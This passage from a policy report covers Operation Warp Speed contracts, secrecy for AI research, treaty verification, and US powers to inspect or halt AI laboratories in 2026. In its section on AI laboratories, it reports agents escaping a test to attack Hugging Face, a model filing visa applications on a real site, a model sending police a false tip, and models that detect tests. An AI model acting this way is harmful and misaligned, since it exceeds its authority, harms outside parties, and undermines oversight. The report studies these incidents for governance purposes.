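| When the government paid | As Moderna reached milestones, before authorization | After authorization, as doses arrived |
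| Officials inside the factories | Yes | No |
| Right to have another firm make the vaccine if the company quit | Yes | No |
| Emergency authorization | December 18, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |

Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed cash. Pfizer could pay for its own trials and factories, and because it took no development money, the government could not negotiate the same access or rights it had with Moderna. The government could have ended the Pfizer deal at no cost if the company had stopped work because its vaccine was unsafe or ineffective. If Moderna's vaccine had failed, the government would already have paid for the development work and milestones.

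Pfizer's higher price partly reflects that risk. Moderna also qualified for a $3 bonus per dose because it won authorization before January 31, 2021. If the April award is spread over the first order, the cost per dose is

$12.25 + $3.00 + ($430 million ÷ 100 million doses) = $19.55

This figure is almost exactly what Pfizer charged. Moderna's true figure was higher because the government later added money for its final trial, but the development work was also used for doses after the first 100 million.

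Moderna gave up less than the table might suggest. Officials could watch production and obtain data on it, but they did not get the formula. They could bring in another manufacturer if Moderna made a business decision to stop production or went bankrupt, but not if Moderna had quality problems or raised its price, or if they simply wanted a second company to make more. Even when this right applied, the new manufacturer would have needed suitable factories and Moderna's know-how, the kind of knowledge American firms lacked when they tried to use German patents.

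Officials therefore controlled which companies got money, how soon factories started and who got scarce supplies, while the companies controlled the science. The government could also order Moderna to stop work, but if the company carried on anyway, the only consequence under the contract was that it would get no extra payment.

### How much rested on earlier work

Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine about eleven months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years.

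Some of the work was done before Operation Warp Speed began. The Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, and NIH scientists later contributed to Moderna's Covid vaccine. Research on earlier coronaviruses had shown which protein to target. Janssen used the same altered cold virus as in its Ebola vaccine, and one of the six companies could use results from more than ten earlier animal safety studies. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes this earlier investment as crucial, as it had been for penicillin and radar.

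### What the program was worth

Economists generally thought the government should spend more. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in economic and health losses through 2021. Spread over the 22 months from March 2020, that is about $24 billion a day, more than the program had committed in total by March 2021. This average exaggerates what a vaccine could save, because vaccination takes months and cannot undo earlier losses. But if an earlier vaccine avoided a tenth of the daily loss, getting it about eight days sooner would have covered the program's cost.

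In 2021 economists estimated in *Science* that the capacity to make 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or over $5,800 per course. The US government paid Pfizer $39 for each two-dose course.

These figures show that an early vaccine was valuable. They don't show that Operation Warp Speed made it early, and there are good reasons for doubt:

- Pfizer was the first to win authorization and took no federal development money. The promise of a large order may have encouraged it, but it had been testing its vaccine on people before it signed. BioNTech did have public money, from the German government.
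- Moderna began its first human trial in March 2020, two months before the program existed, and its first development award came in April. Officials were already paying for vaccines before anyone used the name.
- Covid was spreading so fast that the trials quickly had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A rarer disease would have taken longer, whatever the budget.
- Britain, China and Russia also produced vaccines quickly.

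The program also missed its production target of 300 million doses. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of that. Two of the six candidates, AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's, never won authorization in the United States, although the government had signed initial production deals worth $3 billion for them. Officials had backed several candidates because they expected some to fail, so this doesn't prove the money was wasted.

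The program probably mattered most for Moderna, which could hardly have paid for a 30,000-person trial and a large supply of doses by itself, and least for Pfizer's science. The program's clearest achievement was having doses ready when the trials ended. Americans began getting shots on December 14, three days after the first authorization.

### Compared with the Second World War

In February 2020 Peter Navarro, an economic adviser to President Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Operation Warp Speed most resembled the Manhattan Project in backing several approaches at once. The OSRD had backed five ways of making material for the atomic bomb and started planning pilot plants for all of them before anybody knew which would work. By early 1943 two had failed.

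Gross and Sampat find more differences than similarities between the OSRD and the pandemic program. The OSRD worked on dozens of problems. Most of the pandemic program's money went through BARDA, a small health agency, and about three-quarters of BARDA's pandemic contracts were for vaccines. The OSRD's money went mainly to universities, but by 2020 the skills to make a vaccine were in companies.

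Wartime researchers also had a different customer, the military, which could tell them what it needed and order soldiers to use the result. Covid vaccines had to reach the whole population through states, pharmacies and hospitals. The first weeks went badly, and some states did not know how many doses they would receive.

Nobody coordinated the rest of the research as the wartime medical committee had done when it divided scarce penicillin among investigators. In 2020 many separate trials of hydroxychloroquine competed for the same patients. Allies also cooperated far less than they had during the war, although Gross and Sampat compare China's release of the virus's genetic sequence to the British mission that brought the magnetron to America in 1940.

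Gross and Sampat, writing in June 2021 without access to internal records, called the program "notoriously opaque." They could not say how officials had set priorities or why BARDA had the leading role. They suggest that slow peer review may have made it harder for the NIH to change direction quickly. In their work on the wartime model, they also warn against generalizing from it too freely.

The program ended more cleanly than many wartime measures. The Biden administration dropped the name in January 2021, and the partnership dissolved on December 31 of that year, when the health department took over its work, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report* (2022). The national emergency over Covid continued for more than a year after that.

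### Stopping the money in 2025

BARDA kept paying for mRNA research after the pandemic. On August 5, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the agency would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. He claimed that the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. Many vaccine researchers disagreed. Trials in 2020 had found both mRNA Covid vaccines about 95 percent effective, though their protection against infection weakened as the virus changed.

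Kennedy needed no new law or declared emergency, because federal contracts usually let the government end them when it decides this is in its interest, and officials could reject new proposals. That May, the department had already cancelled its support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, including a $590 million award made in January.

Like the earlier funding pauses in biology, the cancellations stopped only work that depended on federal money. Moderna and Pfizer still sold their Covid vaccines. Moderna found another funder for its bird flu vaccine that December, when CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million to the final trial.

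## Could a government keep AI research secret?

The race for a Covid vaccine began when Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence, which let any laboratory start work. Some people who worry about AI want governments to be able to stop AI discoveries from spreading in the same way. They hope to slow rival countries and criminals, or to help halt the research altogether.

### What there is to hide

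An AI laboratory's ideas include algorithmic insights, which let it train or run a better model with the same computing power. Its most valuable file holds the model weights, the numbers that training produces. It also has results on research automation, which show how much of its researchers' work its AI systems can do and how it got the systems to do it.

Insights are the hardest to contain because researchers publish them or take them to their next employer without copying any files. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that they are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race toward superintelligence, so he would presumably welcome a way to contain insights.

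Other people can also find the same insight independently. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 at mid-2025 prices, which many universities and start-ups could afford. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody with eight chips may not be able to tell that they have found something important.

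Model weights spread through theft or release. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. Some developers also release their weights publicly, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher thinks groups relying on open-source work might be several months behind the frontier.

Automating AI research would make stolen weights much more valuable. In June 2026 Scher still described human researchers as important to AI development. But if a model could do the research alone, a thief who copied its weights would need only chips to do the same research.

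How much is a secret insight worth? MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A rival whose methods are *m* months out of date would therefore need

3^(m/12) times as many operations

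to train an equally good model. That is about 1.7 times as many at six months and three times at a year. A rival with enough chips could simply pay this price, and would pay less if it made discoveries of its own. Single breakthroughs can matter more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of average progress, and Google researchers published it in 2017.

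### Why patent secrecy barely applies

A secrecy order can't cover training methods that an AI laboratory keeps as trade secrets, and the laboratory has little reason to patent them. A patent would disclose the method to competitors, and the laboratory could hardly tell whether a rival was using it in a private data center.

Gross found that wartime secrecy orders drove specialist firms away from patenting, which suggests that frequent orders would leave the Patent Office with even fewer applications to review. Congress could make laboratories report their discoveries, as the Atomic Energy Act does for some nuclear inventions, but it would have to say which discoveries.

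### A born-secret category for AI

Mark and Scher discuss a law that would treat AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear research, so that a sensitive finding would be secret no matter who made it. They call classification a sound policy, but they expect legal problems.

The first difficulty is that the government may lack the legal authority to keep AI research secret. Some argue that no agency can classify it under existing law, so Congress would have to pass a new statute.

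The First Amendment would be harder to satisfy. Engineers write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them with one another, much as Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption program, so courts would probably treat the algorithms as speech. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one, and Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably doesn't protect them. A law against passing on weights therefore has a better chance in court than a law against publishing algorithmic insights, but a born-secret category would mainly have to cover those insights.

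To stop a publication, the government would have to show that publishing threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case. When the judge restrained *The Progressive*, the damage a hydrogen bomb could do was well known. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of the damage AI could do. A court might be more willing to allow a restraint if the author worked for a company, because commercial speech gets less protection than academic speech.

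The law would also have to define what is secret, which is much harder for software than for plutonium. The draft treaty restricts training improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", but does not restrict research on uses such as medical diagnosis. However, a faster way to train a diagnostic model may also be a faster way to train a general one. An engineer at an advertising company who halves the cost of training its model might immediately possess Restricted Data, and would then commit a crime by explaining her method to a colleague without clearance.

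An international office would decide which research the treaty covers and revise the list as the field changed. An American agency would struggle to keep such a list current. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment between them, so one revision could take seven or eight months. Congress could waive these steps, and rules about military matters are already exempt from the comment period.

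Prosecutors who charge someone with leaking may have to reveal more secrets at the trial, so agencies often prefer to discipline the leaker internally. Internal discipline works for officials and contractors, who can lose their clearances, but it would do little against a researcher who had already left a private laboratory.

The treaty would also go well beyond secrecy. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the most dangerous AI research, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues list the born-secret doctrine, secrecy orders and the rule on deemed exports as precedents, but those mostly stop people from sharing what they know rather than from doing research.

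### Export control moves from weights to chips

Export law can cover weights more easily than ideas, because it is clearer whether a file has crossed a border. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls on chips and added the weights of the most advanced models to the export control list. The rule exempted weights that the developer had already published.

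According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the old one and removed the entry for weights.

Enforcing the export control on weights would probably have done little to keep them secret, because companies already guard weights they want to keep private and thieves would ignore the license requirement. The control would have mattered most to a company that wanted to run its best model in a foreign data center, where the weights might be easier to steal.

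The new rule controls computing power instead. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding limits on buying American chips by renting them in other countries. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can also need authorization if their owner starts renting them to such customers.

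The legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it once thought it lacked the authority.

The rule applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) in The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet that takes the figure from TechCrunch. That is more than 90 times the computing capacity used for half of the innovations Barnett studied. A Chinese laboratory could test new ideas while staying below the limit, though it would have trouble training a leading model on rented chips. The rule makes an American insight harder to use abroad but doesn't keep it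 secret.

### Who would learn less

As with nuclear secrets, the argument for keeping AI research secret is that it delays others. The argument is probably strongest for criminals, who can't train a leading model and have to wait until somebody publishes a method or releases weights. A hostile state can learn the same things by spying, hiring researchers and running its own experiments. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so secrecy would have only a short lead to protect.

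Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the Manhattan Project's leaks, is more skeptical. According to Hatz, Ord thinks that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak key ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind. Ord was arguing against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because a small lead would leave hardly any time to do it. Even if Ord is right, secrecy might still delay rivals by months, and a government might want that time to repair its computer networks or prepare for a new weapon.

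Secrecy would deny outside researchers the published methods and open weights they need to look for dangerous behavior and check companies' safety claims. That research would shrink to whatever the laboratories and cleared officials chose to do. Hatz also reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organization and weaken the trust rivals need to cooperate.

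Whistleblowers would be worse off, because warning the public that automated research had gone wrong would mean describing results that the law had made secret. The Atomic Energy Act punishes some disclosures with years in prison. Congress could let employees take such warnings to a regulator or a committee without punishment, but the public would then hear only what that body decided to pass on.

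Secrecy could also concentrate power. If only a few companies and agencies are allowed to know how to build the best models, nobody else can compete with them or easily criticize them. Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection to their treaty, that it could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and one to ten people could control it. That is a reason to halt the research, but classifying it and letting it continue would leave the same few people in charge, with fewer outsiders watching them.

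### What inspectors could see

A ban on research needs inspectors, because countries would not trust each other to obey it. Scher collected 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban, but did not decide which research it should cover.

Companies that already train leading models would be the easiest to watch. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at American nuclear plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would never see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

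Outside testers could also check whether a company's models had improved more than its permitted methods could explain. Test scores would only be a reason to investigate further, since researchers can't yet predict reliably how good a model will be, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

Scher especially values reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would want a big data center to train a powerful model with it. If inspectors reviewed all the training in big data centers, the group could not use its algorithm there.

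Inspectors would mostly miss work on computers they didn't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, because researchers could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones. Eight H100 chips are too few to find reliably. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for searching suspicious sites. The treaty lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

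Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and spies to detect hidden projects, and both methods depend on people who know about the project. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to keep track of. He also guesses, in what he calls a speculative estimate, that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Research automation would undermine this approach, because a project run by copies of an AI model would have few employees to interview or recruit, though governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people and with fewer legal objections.

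Scher is unsure whether verification would work, and he warns that governments could use the same methods for surveillance or political repression. Badly drawn boundaries might also lead officials to inspect scientists outside AI.

### Chips instead of uranium

The nuclear monopoly depended on government ownership of the bomb's materials, but an algorithm needs no such material. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them propose controlling advanced chips instead.

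Chips suit the role in some ways. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. China is developing its own suppliers, but Scher and colleagues still think that governments could monitor production. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide, while small ones are not:

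| H100s or equivalent | What the number marks | Could investigators find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 | Enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied | Not reliably |
| 16 | The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored sites | With difficulty |
| 750 | The 2026 export rule's threshold | Unclear |
| 10,000 | A large data center | Probably |
| 100,000 | The very largest data centers | Easily |

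The comparison with plutonium also fails because chips aren't radioactive, so instruments can't detect them the same way. And unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied, and anyone who has them can skip the training that needed so many chips.

The biggest difference is that physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nothing fixes how much computing a powerful model needs. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do that many, and about a week to do a hundredth as many. If better algorithms keep cutting the requirement to a third each year, the time until a week's work on sixteen chips matches today's two-year run is

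log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

New ideas therefore gradually weaken any control that rests on chips, which is why MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as computing power.

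## Could a government inspect, direct or stop an AI laboratory?

A treaty like MIRI's would need officials who can inspect AI laboratories and order them to stop. As of December 2026, American officials can ask to inspect them, and the companies often agree. Their power to order a stop is much less clear. The work they would control is also changing quickly, because the laboratories have begun to hand it to their own models.

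### How much research the models do

Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. That was the August figure, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" the same month in *Research acceleration*. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can finish a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

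Both companies measured themselves, and they measured different things, so the figures can't be compared. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares that autumn, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That gave it a reason to want a high figure, though a high figure also invites regulation. In a small outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

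The laboratories also stopped some of their own work in 2026, mostly after their agents did things nobody had asked for. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, press reports from September, and Common Dreams describe the pauses below. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.

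| Announced | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyberattack tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it trusts its new safeguards |
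| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. The companies announced all these pauses as their own decisions, and outsiders mostly could not verify what had stopped. The pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop important work for weeks and survive, but they were short, and two of the main rivals paused at about the same time.

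### What Washington has

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On December 3 the companies agreed with the administration to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

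Trump's Super Intelligence Force oversees this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The window closes on February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss any new laws or rules.

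The force's firmest demand is that companies report incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The force then told companies that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation, not voluntary. It named no penalty for companies that refuse, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In November, the officials changed their approach and urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cited Bloomberg.

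A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. Federal agencies have published voluntary practices that could shorten such delays, including logs that nobody can secretly alter and reports on near-misses.

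A Justice Department task force announced on November 5 coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI. It focuses mainly on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open a case or bring charges, which could slow them down, according to National Law Review. The task force has no authority to license a laboratory or supervise its research.

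The rules that bind AI laboratories come mainly from the states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to *United States*, a summary of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws help outsiders see what a company is doing, but they were not written to let an official halt a training run.

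No federal statute expressly gives an official that power either. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the president could even force companies to submit models for testing. They thought using emergency economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934 would stretch those laws too far, and that the Defense Production Act was an imperfect fit. Ordering a halt would be a bigger step than ordering a test. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop an unfair business practice, but it would struggle to show that a model nobody outside the company has used is harming consumers.

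Officials may not need a statute if a company is afraid to refuse them. The centrifuge companies of the 1960s probably stopped their research for that reason. AI companies also have reasons to comply, because they want government contracts, permission to export and protection from lawsuits. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, so a request will not always be enough.

### What Congress might add

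Several bills would fill the gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Of these, only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would directly limit how fast companies may improve their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a fourth bill, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the bill Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar.

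| Bill | What it would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, limits on the growth of capabilities, and emergency halts | Most rules start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | No release of an advanced model without approval | Approval comes at release, after much of the research |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits and blocking of dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
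| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day | Leaves out incidents in structured tests and models not offered to others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary halt for some advanced models, and up to 20 years in prison | Officials must decide which systems count |

The weakness in the Kill Switch Act is serious because the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

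Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they can't override a veto alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every member votes, an override needs 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

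### A register and a license

Congress could model such a law on the select agent program, but the duty to register would have to depend on something other than possessing a germ. Most proposals use computing power or money. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act covered companies that trained models with more than about 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. In 2024, the Commerce Department expected a rule with the same computing threshold to cover no more than 15 companies. The revenue test would leave out a start-up that had raised billions from investors but hadn't sold anything.

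Better algorithms would weaken this threshold, as they would the limits in MIRI's treaty. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of about 5.2 (3^1.5) during an 18-month wait before the rules started. The regulator would need the power to lower the threshold without returning to Congress.

A license could instead depend on research automation, which is closer to what worries people. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a blueprint, published by a leading developer in June, which proposed that a federal center measure how far AI systems are improving themselves. But companies can easily relabel who led a project. Suppose a laboratory needs a license once models lead half of its research, and its models lead 600 of its 1,000 projects a month. If managers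 write a two-line instruction at the start of 200 of those 600 projects and call themselves the leaders, the models' share falls from 60 to 40 percent, although the models are doing the same work.

An inspector could measure something harder to relabel, such as the computing power a laboratory uses to run AI agents for research. She would also want to see the laboratory's plans for large training runs, its agents' logs and permissions, how it protects model weights, and its records of near-misses. Somebody who worked in the building every day would probably see more than a visitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

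A laboratory could still evade a license by splitting a training run among affiliates, renting chips abroad or moving the research into a subsidiary. If the license applied only to releases, the laboratory could keep its best model private and use it to design the next one. Unlike the Reedley laboratory, a leading AI laboratory can't hide its existence, because it has thousands of employees and enormous electricity bills, but it can hide what it does with its chips.

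### Contracts for safety work

A government could also pay laboratories for work it wants done, as the wartime OSRD did. A similar office could buy better protection for model weights, software that catches agents exceeding their instructions, and tests that a model can't recognize as tests. It could hire universities and security firms as well as AI laboratories. The arrangement would cover only organizations that signed contracts, and inspectors would see only what those contracts allowed.

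Money alone would not persuade the largest laboratories, which have far more private money than the government spends on AI. They could turn down federal money and the inspections that came with it, as Pfizer did in 2020. The government would have to offer things that investors can't supply, such as intelligence about foreign hackers or protection from lawsuits. The OSRD could offer draft deferments and scarce materials.

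A laboratory could evade the purpose of a contract without breaking it. It could assign its less able staff, define the work narrowly or keep its automated research out of scope. It might also spend the money it saved on training bigger models. Some safety work could speed up research automation, because a laboratory that can supervise its agents better will trust more of them with experiments. A contract for safety work gives officials no way to stop a laboratory's other work, and the worst penalty is usually the loss of the contract.

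### A milestone on January 11, 2027

Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, an AI laboratory tells the Super Intelligence Force that its models led half of its research in December. Its newest model will start designing a successor the next morning. Nothing has gone wrong and nobody has broken a law. The company has signed the accord, and Congress has extended the Defense Production Act past its December expiry date.

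| Tool | Day 1 (January 12) | Day 30 (February 10) | Day 180 (July 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Officials ask the company to wait | The auditor is at work and the board committee may have met | Findings, if the company shares them |
| Incident reporting | Nothing to report | Nothing, unless an agent misbehaves | A record of any incidents |
| Voluntary federal testing | Officials ask for the model | First results | Tests of later models |
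| Demand for information under the Defense Production Act | A letter asking for plans and logs | Some answers, or a lawsuit | Regular reports, or a court fight |
| Rated order for chips | An order goes to the cloud company | A slower run, or a lawsuit | More delay, or a court ruling |
| Safety contract | A draft or letter of intent | Negotiations, and perhaps some early work | First security improvements |
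| New licensing law | Nothing | Hearings | A statute at best, with most rules still to come |

These are guesses, but past programs give some idea of the pace. Officials took a median of 54 days to sign the vaccine agreements of 2020. Ball and Frazier suggest that companies let the government test models for two or three weeks before release. By Anthropic's measure, the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months, so the laboratory could be very different by July.

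The company's own decision on day 1 therefore matters most. If it agrees to wait, officials can test the model and start arranging better security. Amodei has suggested that a law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors. A wait that began on January 11 would end between March 12 and April 11. That is probably long enough for tests and a contract, but not for passing a new law.

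Now suppose the SAFE AI Act had become law the previous week. The Commerce secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, so she could stop the work on day 1. But the government's evaluators would not yet be inside the company, so she would have to rely mostly on what the company had told her. A laboratory might not send a report that it expected to trigger a halt. From the first day, the law would therefore also need to require laboratories to report milestones and penalize them for hiding any.

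### Stronger powers, and who would use them

Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their actions harder to understand (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, officials who wait for better evidence of danger may find it harder to get. Amodei wants binding rules and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

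Others worry about who would hold the power. In November, the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about the center's independence. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's board restored its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month after Trump lobbied the directors. A president who could also suspend an AI company's license would have a much stronger way to reward friends and punish critics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical.

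Independent auditors might reduce the danger. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private verifiers, and the largest developers would each have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But a verifier that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, and the secretary would still decide whether to act.

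The main argument against any halt is the fear of losing to China, and Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. If the American lead is about six months, as MIRI's researchers estimated, a complete halt of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it. Amodei's waiting period would use up less of the lead, because the company could keep doing research without the new model's help, but each new model would bring another delay. A delay could also protect the lead if the company used it to secure its weights, since a rival that stole them would catch up at once. Amodei said that improving security was one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay.
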